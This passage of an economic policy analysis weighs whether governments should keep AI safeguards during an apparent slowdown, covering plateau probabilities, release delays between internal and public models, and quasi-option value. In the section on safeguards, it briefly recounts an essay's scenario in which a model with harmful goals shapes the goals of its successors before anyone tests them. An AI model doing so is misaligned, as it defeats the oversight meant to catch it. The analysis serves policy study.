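The decision table in the previous section used p, the chance that progress resumes within two years. On these assumptions, p is 45% after one year without progress and 30% after three. A government should keep its safeguards until p falls to its threshold. If the safeguards would prevent all of the harm, the threshold is 10%, and p reaches it after about six years. If they would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the threshold is 40%, and p reaches it after about twenty months. In neither case does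 the government need to be certain that the plateau is lasting before it dismantles the safeguards.

The results depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

| Chance that the plateau is lasting | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 20%, lulls average 2 years | 29% | 53% | 75% |
| Prior 5%, lulls average 2 years | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Prior 50%, lulls average 2 years | 62% | 82% | 92% |
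| Prior 20%, lulls average 6 years | 23% | 29% | 37% |

The main evidence for choosing between these rows is two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. Historians usually date the first from about 1974 to 1980, after a critical report to the British government and cuts in American defence funding, and the second from about 1987 to 1993, after the market for specialised AI computers failed. Both lasted around six years, which favours the bottom row of the table, but two cases cannot establish an average. If a lull's chance of ending stays constant over time, the 95% confidence interval for the average length runs from about 2 to 50 years.

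The AI winters are also poor matches for a modern slowdown. Historians date them by funding and enthusiasm, because nobody was measuring frontier capability with tests like today's. AI was then mostly a publicly funded research field, but now it is a large industry with paying customers. That could speed up recovery or make a collapse in investment more damaging.

The 20% prior is just as weakly supported. Both winters ended, so the record contains no permanent plateau. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, gives a 25% chance that the next one would be permanent. With only two cases, though, that figure comes mostly from the formula's starting assumption. For a government that plans five years ahead, both winters would have counted as lasting plateaus. The Government Office for Science describes five scenarios, two of which have progress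 slowing by 2030, and deliberately gives no probability for any of the five.

### The record of plateau claims

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports within days, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Many readers concluded that AI had hit a "scaling wall". In December OpenAI announced its second reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. According to Obsolete, it raised the best scores on some of the hardest mathematics, programming and science tests by double-digit percentages. The next widespread plateau scare followed the launch of GPT-5 and also proved to be a false alarm.

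The 2024 reports were probably right that pre-training was yielding less at the time, but it was a mistake to assume that overall progress would slow too. Suppose that pre-training supplies half of the 0.25 doublings a month in the earlier example, and its contribution then halves. Overall growth falls by a quarter if everything else stays the same, but it doesn't fall at all if better reasoning makes up the difference. Detecting a fall of a quarter would take ten models, or eighteen months, which is long enough for developers to find another source of gains.

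Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had himself predicted a best score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

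In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The record then was about 5 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. By November the best models had reached about a working week, although METR measured that on a different set of tasks.

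This record is a good reason to distrust a plateau claim based on one disappointing model, but a much weaker reason to think that no plateau will come. The forecasts Todd scored all covered the same eighteen months of fast progress, so their errors are closer to one observation than to hundreds. Forecasters who underestimated progress in that period may well overestimate it once it slows.

### The best evidence for a coming slowdown

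Stanford University's AI100 study asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In its November 2026 report, the panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, finds that scaling is reaching its limits (described in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel attributes the main advances of the past five years to increases in computing power and data, but it now thinks that new high-quality data is running short and that computing for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase of progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason instead. The panel also warns that the report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

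The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) offers more direct evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the METR-based estimates were 33 and 41 times higher. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

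This is strong evidence that benchmark tasks are easier than ordinary work, which METR acknowledges. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because four months is too short to establish a trend and growth can fall short of a forecast without being slower than before. METR's new tests of judgment also suggest that benchmark tasks are easier than ordinary work. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. Staff judged none of the evaluations good enough, although Opus 5.5 came close and every model a year earlier had fallen clearly short.

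Naam's argument about resources in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) is more relevant to a lasting plateau. He argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that the process by which AI helps improve AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If so, progress must slow when developers can no longer keep raising their spending. The AI100 panel's judgment that AI "is not yet paying its way" makes that limit seem closer. But Todd counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year, though revenue is not profit. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and admits that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. If a shortage of money caused the next slowdown, changes in investment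 and revenue might reveal it well before six new models had come out.

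## How can public releases suggest a plateau that does not exist inside the companies?

AI companies use their newest models before releasing them, so outsiders see progress later than staff do. The known cases suggest a delay of roughly one to six months. A few months without visible progress can therefore be misleading, but the delay is too short to explain a whole year without it.

A delay does not make progress look slower just by existing. If a company released every model exactly three months after its staff began using it, outsiders would see the same rate of improvement, three months late. Progress looks slower only while the delay is getting longer. If capability inside the company grows at a steady rate g, and the delay lengthens by r months every month, public models improve at the rate

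g(1 − r).

If the delay grows from one month to six over ten months, r is 0.5 and public progress appears to run at half speed. If it grows by the same amount in five months, r is 1 and public progress appears to stop. A company whose delay stays between one and six months can therefore create a false plateau of five months at most. When it later shortens the delay, public models improve faster than the internal ones did, which can look like a sudden acceleration.

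### Why companies hold models back

Safety testing usually hides progress only briefly. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that its author produced with Claude Opus 4.6 and then spot-checked, gives the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, a safety lab, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments would have taken much longer. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. If every developer extended outside testing from one week to four, the public would see one extra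 lull of about three weeks, and then progress at the old pace.

A model may also cost too much to offer to millions of people. A Hacker News thread on the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026, quotes a price of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that seven months later Google put Gemini 4 Carbon on general sale at $2 and $10, rates due to double in December. Prices are a poor guide to costs, especially across companies, but a fall this large suggests that expense keeps a capability out of public view for months rather than years. If an expensive model is on general sale, testers with a sufficient budget can still measure what it can do.

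Companies can withhold dangerous abilities for much longer. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 doesn't have those safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Someone who tested Fable 5 on cyberattacks could easily conclude that AI had stopped improving at them, and would keep getting the same test results while the safeguards stayed in place.

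*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also refuses prompts related to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company that sells its best model gives rivals something to copy and a tool for their own research. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink describes how early access to internal models could extend a company's lead. Of the reasons to withhold a model, secrecy towards rivals could last longest, because no test result or price cut would end it, and a company has little reason to announce it. The main limit is commercial, since an unreleased model brings in no revenue and a competitor may release an equally good one first.

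Government-requested delays have so far lasted weeks. US export controls kept Fable 5 off the market from 12 June to 1 July 2026, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

Product names affect what people expect, as happened with GPT-5, even though they don't delay anything. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon share a version number, although Google announced them four weeks apart and called Carbon its strongest model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for the same model. The false impression can end once someone publishes measurements.

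### The known intervals

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes the company's warning that it would release nothing with this level of mathematical ability "for several months". GPT-5 came out less than three weeks later. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models. It was well behind in mathematics, so people who took GPT-5 as the limit of what OpenAI could do were mistaken. But a research prototype that excels at olympiad problems may be unimpressive elsewhere, so this result is weak evidence that OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its products in general.

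The OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek thought a public release was possible by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The Decoder reported that Tworek later promised a "much better version" in the coming months. OpenAI therefore had in mind a delay of around five months, perhaps more.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported "a striking leap" in benchmark scores, but only selected partners got access. The public got Fable 5 in June, about three and a half months after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was a newer model, so this gap is only a rough measure of the delay.

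Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity teams. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind programme, which had more than 650 partners and checked applicants' backgrounds. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced the general release on 10 November, 13 days after the unveiling, the same interval as for Argon.

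| Model | Start of known interval | Results public | General release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Possible by end of 2025, said Tworek | About 5 months, as planned |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (internal use) | 7 April 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 | About 3.5 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (announcement) | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days, plus internal use |
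| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 (announcement) | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 13 days, plus internal use |

Companies often publish a model's results long before they sell it. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Carbon reached the top of a leading capability index while only cyber defenders could use it, so anyone who read the news knew that AI had improved. In the Mythos case, the improvement itself was hidden from the public for only the first six weeks of the three and a half months.

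The estimate of one to six months is a judgement based on four models at three companies. The lower end allows for a few weeks of internal use before a release like Carbon's, and the upper end is slightly longer than the delay OpenAI planned for its olympiad model. Long delays attract attention, so these cases may exaggerate the usual gap. But a company could have kept a model for a year without anyone outside knowing. If time horizons double every four months, a gap of one to six months means that the best internal models can handle tasks 1.2 to 2.8 times as long as those the best public models can handle.

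### Whether safeguards widen the gap

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that governments and companies should not delay a model's public release unless they also slow development and internal use. If AI comes to do most of the work of building its successors, it argues, staff would use one model to produce a better one, and that one to produce another, while the public still had the first. If a model with harmful goals did this work, it could shape the goals of later models well before anyone tested them for release. Meanwhile, politicians and outside researchers would be responding to older systems, and only a few people would control the strongest. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

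The essay accepts that public release helps rivals with their own AI research, which it calls plausibly the biggest downside, and that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. The claim about harmful goals depends on a chain of events that may never happen. The claim about visibility is much easier to accept, because the public can fall behind even if every model behaves perfectly.

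The essay names the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the laws that could widen the gap between internal and public progress, because they attach duties to public release. A fixed testing period would delay every model equally, so after an initial lull public progress would return to the internal pace. But if AI research speeds up, the same delay hides more progress. A three-month delay conceals a 1.7-fold increase in time horizon when horizons double every four months, and a 2.8-fold increase when they double every two. A government that lengthens its tests might also mistake the resulting lull for a plateau and cut the testers' budget.

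### Evidence against a large hidden lead

Companies now release models very quickly. Google announced Carbon about two weeks after it opened Argon to everyone, and outside tests that last a few days delay a release only briefly. Frequent releases do not prove that the gap between internal and public models is small, since a company could steadily release models that are all six months old. But competition discourages that, especially when a rival is about to release something better.

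If companies were hiding a surge, their internal records should show it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. Decrypt reported in October that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is good evidence against a hidden surge at Google in October, but it is not evidence of a plateau, because the index was still rising. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the report unless the situation changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser standard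 than Google's assessors.

OpenAI's agents have had mixed results on research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

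Benchmarks make AI look far more capable than the companies' internal figures do. Naam thinks this is because benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and such tasks tend to be less messy than research. An extrapolation from benchmark scores put the frontier time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, at an 80% success rate. By Naam's calculation, that was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. If Naam is right, people who follow public benchmarks see more progress than the companies' own researchers do, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

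OpenAI's figures fit less well with Naam's claim that AI's performance on real work is improving slowly. Between March and October, the odds of success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled, from about 0.30 to 0.85. OpenAI's models have reached 80% success, or odds of 4, on tasks of about 16 minutes. The odds therefore fall by a factor of 4.7 as tasks lengthen about elevenfold, from 16 minutes to three hours. If the odds fell with length in the same way in March, the improvement since then is equivalent to handling tasks about five times as long, or one doubling every three months. That is close to the pace on METR's benchmarks. The estimate is crude because it uses only three figures, and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of task over time. It also covers March to October, while Naam found slow growth from June to October, so a fast spring followed by a slower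 summer would fit both.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its time horizon would look very short even if it were good at every feasible task. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam complains that Anthropic has published no comparable data and made METR redact the most compelling evidence from the assessment it published in November, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is ahead.

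Staff can also misjudge their own models. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, early claims inside Anthropic that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions did not hold up. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the advances behind the model to human research. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were "research-sensitive".

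### What to infer from a quiet period

An official learns very little from three months without better public models, because an ordinary release delay could explain them. If no leading company released a better model for a year, delay alone could explain it only if the delay had grown by twelve months, which is twice the upper end of the estimated range. A real slowdown would then be a much more likely explanation.

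A lull in releases at one company is weaker evidence of a plateau than a lull at every leading company. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months, and it scored 23 points higher than the previous such model on a general capability index. Anyone who followed only Google's larger models would have seen no progress for seven months, although Gemini 3.8 Flash had already gained 11 of those 23 points. Even a lull at every leading company may have another shared cause, such as a government waiting period or an agreed pause, but officials would usually know about those.

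To check whether a lull is real, an official needs each company's scores for its strongest internal model and its public models on the same tests, including tests of abilities blocked in the public versions. A large difference would show that progress has continued inside the company. The dates when staff began using the last several models would show whether the delay before public release has been growing. Success rates on internal work are useful only if the company repeats a fixed set of tasks, because researchers tend to give better agents harder work. California already requires frontier developers to report on risks from internal use, but those reports can leave out the scores and dates.

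## What is it worth to wait for evidence before an irreversible choice?

A government that keeps its safeguards through a year of slow AI progress can reconsider afterwards with more evidence, whereas one that has dismantled them may be unable to act on that evidence. In the earlier decision table, keeping the safeguards was worthwhile if progress had at least a 10% chance of resuming. Being able to reconsider after a year can lower that threshold to about 5%, but only if the evidence is good enough to change the decision and the government can still remove the safeguards once it no longer needs them.

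### A second look after one year

Suppose again that preparedness costs 1 unit a year and would prevent the whole loss of 20. This time progress can resume only in the second year, and evidence from the first year shows for certain whether it will. A government that dismantles its preparedness can't rebuild it in time. The probability that progress resumes, p, is 8%.

| Cost of each plan | Progress resumes in year two (8%) | The plateau lasts (92%) | Expected cost |
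|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle now | 20 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Keep for both years | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Keep for one year, then decide | 2 | 1 | 1.08 |

If the government had to choose between the first two plans, it should dismantle at once. The third plan is cheaper than either, because the government pays 1 for the first year and pays for the second only if it learns that progress will resume. The second year adds 0.08 on average.

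If the government maintains preparedness for a year and then decides, the expected cost is 1 + p, where p is the probability that the slowdown is temporary. Dismantling it now has an expected cost of 20p, so waiting is cheaper when p is above 1/19, or about 0.053. If preparedness averts only a share e of the loss, the threshold becomes 1/(20e − 1). When e is 0.25, the threshold is 0.25, compared with 0.40 when the government had to commit for two years.

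Nothing can go wrong in the first year of this example, so that year's spending buys only the ability to respond in the second. The spending is worth less if the government could respond without it. In the earlier rebuilding example, a government could avert 60% of the loss by spending 3. Under those assumptions, dismantling costs 11p instead of 20p, and the threshold for keeping preparedness for a year rises from 0.053 back to 0.10.

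### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out this argument for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a decision to develop a natural area should account for what people may later learn about its value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form, with two periods and permanent development. By the start of the second period, everyone knows what the land is worth preserved and what it is worth developed.

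Let A be the second-period value of preserving the land and B the value of developing it. Someone who preserves the land in the first period, and expects to learn A and B before choosing again, can expect to get the average of whichever turns out higher, E[max(A, B)]. Someone who expects to learn nothing has to pick the option with the higher average, and gets max(E[A], E[B]). The difference,

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

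is the *quasi-option value*. It is the value of the reversible choice with learning, minus its value without learning. It can't be negative, because a person who learns the facts can always ignore them and make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, simply replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages, which leaves this value out.

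In the AI example, keeping safeguards in the second year costs 1, while lacking them has an 8% chance of costing 20, an expected loss of 1.6. A government that kept its safeguards for the first year and learned nothing would therefore keep them again, at a cost of 1. A government that learned the truth would keep them only in the 8% of cases where they are needed, at an average cost of 0.08. The quasi-option value is the difference, 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The first year's cost is the same with or without learning, so it cancels out.

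The value of waiting doesn't depend on the government disliking risk. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for a different idea that does involve risk aversion. Fisher credits Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) with the clearest interpretation, that quasi-option value is a conditional value of information. The evidence is worth 0.92 to a government that has kept its choice open, and nothing to one that has dismantled everything and can't rebuild. Hanemann also warned that some of the conclusions change when a decision-maker can choose any level of development instead of all or none, as a government can when it cuts part of a testing budget.

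#### How it differs from a real option

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment in a 1994 book. A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Their option value is how much the decision-maker gains from being able to postpone, compared with having to decide now or never. In the AI example, a government that had to decide now or never would dismantle, at a cost of 1.60. Being able to postpone reduces the cost to 1.08, so the option value is 0.52.

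Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they can differ. The quasi-option value of 0.92 is the saving compared with keeping preparedness for both years. Without learning, however, the best plan was to dismantle, which costs 0.40 less. The government therefore gains 0.52 from waiting (0.92 − 0.40), not the full 0.92.

Under Traeger's decision rule, taking the irreversible step now is worthwhile only if its advantage over never taking it exceeds the quasi-option value plus the "simple option value", which is what the decision-maker gains from being able to take the step later even without new evidence. If p is 8%, dismantling has an advantage of 0.40, far less than the quasi-option value of 0.92, so the government should wait. If p is 4%, dismantling costs 0.80 and has an advantage of 1.20 over keeping for both years. The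 quasi-option value is then 0.76 and the simple option value 0.20, for a total of 0.96, so the government should dismantle now even though it would learn something useful by waiting.

Delay can also have a cost. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now gives an expected profit of 1. An investor who waits to learn the return invests only in the good case, for an expected profit of 1.5, but receives it later. Waiting is better only if money received a period later is worth more than two thirds of the same amount today. A company that loses customers while its product is in review faces the same kind of calculation.

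#### Why a larger disaster does not make the evidence more valuable

If the loss in the AI example were 2,000 instead of 20, the quasi-option value would still be 0.92. A government that fears such a loss would stay prepared in the second year even without new evidence. Evidence helps only if it shows that the plateau will last, because the government can then stop paying for preparedness. A larger loss therefore strengthens the case for staying prepared without making it more valuable to learn more before deciding.

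Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, calls a similar result the "good news principle". In that model, a government can cut pollution now or wait ten years to learn how harmful it is. If the expected harm stays the same, the value of waiting depends only on how mild the harm would be in the good case. People tend to think the worst case should decide how long to wait.

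### When safeguards are also hard to remove

The example assumes that the government can drop its safeguards after a year if they prove unnecessary. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that acting too early can lock in poorly designed rules. A testing institute may gain political allies, or companies may have designed their products around a law and prefer to keep it.

Let s be the probability that the government can't remove its oversight after the first year. It still pays 1 in the first year, and 1 in the second if progress resumes. If the plateau lasts, it now has to pay for the second year with probability s. The expected cost of keeping is

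1 + p + (1 − p)s.

When p is 8%, the quasi-option value falls to 0.92(1 − s). If removal is impossible (s = 1), the value is zero and keeping costs 2, the same as if the government had committed to both years at the start. The threshold for p is (1 + s)/(19 + s), which rises from 5.3% when removal is certain to 7.7% when the chances are even and 10% when removal is impossible. With p at 8%, dismantling at once is cheaper if s exceeds about 57%.

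This still treats the problem as lasting only two years, but a small annual cost can add up to a large one if nobody can end it. If unwanted oversight would cost a total of 5 before anyone managed to remove it, even a 20% chance of getting stuck adds 0.92 to the expected cost of keeping it. That brings the total to 2, more than the 1.60 from dismantling it. The calculation slightly understates the case for oversight, which could prove useful if progress resumed some years later.

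#### The same problem in climate policy

Climate economists have studied this conflict for decades. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the damage is certain. But a power company that installs expensive equipment can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait.

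Pindyck's 2001 model shows how easily the answer can change. Cutting emissions costs $2 billion and prevents damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now. If the government can wait ten years to decide, acting now gives up an expected saving of $1.33 billion and prevents $1.24 billion of damage, so waiting is slightly better. But if the pollution clears half as fast, early action prevents $1.49 billion of damage, and the government should act now. It should also act now if it could later recover 90% of the policy's cost. Making a precaution easier to reverse can therefore justify taking it earlier.

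*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analysed the tension between polluting too much and investing too much in pollution control. According to Pindyck's summary, a society that expects to learn faster should pollute less now if pollution control involves no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, the prospect of learning could favour either more or less control.

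Permanent damage favours extra caution only under certain conditions. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that the simplest model of warming met neither of the standard conditions that guarantee this effect, and they derived another that would. In a working paper of the same title, they added learning and irreversibility to an empirical climate model and found that, for most of the values they tried, governments should cut emissions less now if they expect better information about the damage later.

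Uncertainty can favor either waiting or acting immediately. In Pindyck's two-period model, greater uncertainty about the harm from pollution strengthens the case for waiting. Saphores and Carr found that society should curb emissions immediately when uncertainty about how pollution accumulates is large enough. To justify keeping or removing AI safeguards, a minister therefore has to say which mistake is harder to undo, not only that AI is uncertain and some mistakes are permanent.

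For AI, the value of waiting probably differs between policies. A government can stop funding a testing team at the next budget, though it may not be able to rehire the same people. A licensing law could be much harder to repeal, especially if established companies like the protection it gives them. The option argument is therefore stronger for the testing team than for the law, even if both cost the same each year.

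### What economic models of AI recommend

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the argument to the spread of AI through the economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may prove disastrous. If it does, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. The damage increases with the technology's capability.

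Society starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming, and becomes more optimistic as time passes without one:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it arrives if so. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and the average wait for a disaster is twenty years, so λ is 0.05 per year. Twenty years without a disaster reduce μ to about 8%. One year reduces it only to 19.2%, so a government that waited a single year would learn very little.

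The best policy in this model is to let AI spread gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least harm. In the illustration, half of the industries using AI can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about forty years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost sixty if it grows by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay gives up little when future gains are so large. When possible damages are small, faster progress calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that very little is known about the right numbers, so these times are not forecasts.

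The model can mislead during a plateau because its probability of disaster falls with time, regardless of how capable AI is or how many people use it. Five years without a disaster from roughly the same systems is weak evidence that much stronger ones are safe. A government that applied the formula during a slowdown would grow more confident in their safety before it had a chance to observe their dangers.

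Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in a January 2024 draft, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, because he assumes instead that people discover AI's harms by using it. In his two-period model, the more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second.

Suppose using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. If society could not learn whether AI is harmful, it should not adopt it, because the expected result is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 in each period. If full use in the first period would reveal the truth, and society could then stop, adoption is worthwhile. Society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but has a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second, for an expected total of 0.5. If it could not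 stop, it would expect to lose 0.2 in both periods.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the technology without anyone adopting it, which Gans calls "lab learning". When society can reverse adoption, learning through use always favours faster adoption, while lab learning has no effect on the pace. When adoption is permanent, lab learning either favours delay or has no effect, while learning through use makes an optimist more cautious but can lead a moderate pessimist to adopt a little to learn more. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption that learning does not require adoption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology spreads widely, but they list learning from early adoption as a subject for further work.

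Each assumption is reasonable for a different question about preparedness. Officials can use tests and company records to learn whether frontier progress has resumed, without removing any safeguards. But while a rule that delays releases is in force, they may never learn whether it is necessary, because they don't see what would happen without it. Gans's argument supports relaxing such a rule for a trial period, if harm would show up quickly and the government could restore the rule in time. It gives much less support for dropping an incident-reporting law, because incident reports are one way a government would notice harm.

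In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) considers a company that can deploy AI now, wait, or run a small pilot. Deployment has a cost the company can't recover, and the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot brings in no revenue but builds skills that make later deployment more profitable. Piloting is better than waiting only if those skills add more to the expected value of the later decision than the pilot costs.

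In one of Tewari's examples, AI's usefulness rises from 1 to an expected 1.8. If the installed system captures a fifth of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If it captures four fifths, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI and chose the numbers to illustrate the theory, not to estimate real returns. The model also counts only the company's own profits, so it leaves out the public harms that drive the results of the other two models.

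A government could use the same reasoning to decide whether to keep only a small core of its preparedness. Suppose that a few experienced testers cost 0.2 in the first year, and that if progress is about to resume, the government can spend another 1 on expansion in time to avert 60% of the loss. The expected cost is 0.2 + 0.08 × (1 + 8) = 0.92, less than the 1.08 for keeping everything for a year. If the core allowed the government to avert only 30% of the loss, the expected cost would be 1.40, and keeping everything would be better. A small core is good value only if it preserves the skills and legal powers that would take longest to replace.

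### When the year brings no useful evidence

Quasi-option value exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and, as an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis emphasises, an opportunity to learn more. If the government knows it will learn nothing in the first year, the quasi-option value is zero. With p at 8%, it should then dismantle immediately, as in the original table.

A government often will not know in advance whether waiting will produce evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first year settles the question and a 70% chance that it provides no evidence. Keeping preparedness for a year then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1.08 + 0.7 × 2, or about 1.72, compared with 1.60 for dismantling. Waiting has the lower expected cost only if the chance of a clear answer is above about 43%.

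If the government waits anyway and learns nothing, it should still stay prepared for another year. The first unit is already spent, and a second year of preparedness costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 1.6. This is true even though the government would have done better to dismantle everything a year earlier. This makes waiting easy to prolong. If the danger kept receding by a year and the chance of a clear answer stayed at 30% annually, waiting for one would take more than three years on average and cost over 3 units, about twice the expected loss it was meant to avoid.

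Even if evidence arrives, it may be too weak to change the decision. Suppose that after a year the government gets a report that correctly identifies a temporary slowdown or a lasting plateau 60% of the time. If the report points to a lasting plateau, the chance that progress will resume falls from 8% to 5.5%, still above the 5% needed to justify another year of preparedness. The government would keep its safeguards whatever the result, so the report is worth nothing. The report would have to be correct about 79% of the time for waiting to be cheaper than dismantling the safeguards at the start.

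A year of flat results may well not be enough evidence to justify dismantling safeguards. In the earlier example, a year without progress raised the chance of a lasting plateau from 20% to only 29%. A government that plans to keep its safeguards for a year and then decide should therefore ask its analysts now which results would lead it to dismantle them. If they can't name any that are likely to arrive within the year, the government should compare the cost of dismantling now with the full cost of staying prepared, without assuming that it will be able to stop early.

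## What is lost when oversight is dismantled, and how fast can it be rebuilt?

A government that has dismantled its AI oversight can still issue an emergency order within days. Rebuilding a capable testing team would probably take a year or two, and passing a new law could take longer. Some losses are permanent, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The United States provided a partial test in 2026, when an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone decided it wanted a say in what they released.

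### What a government loses

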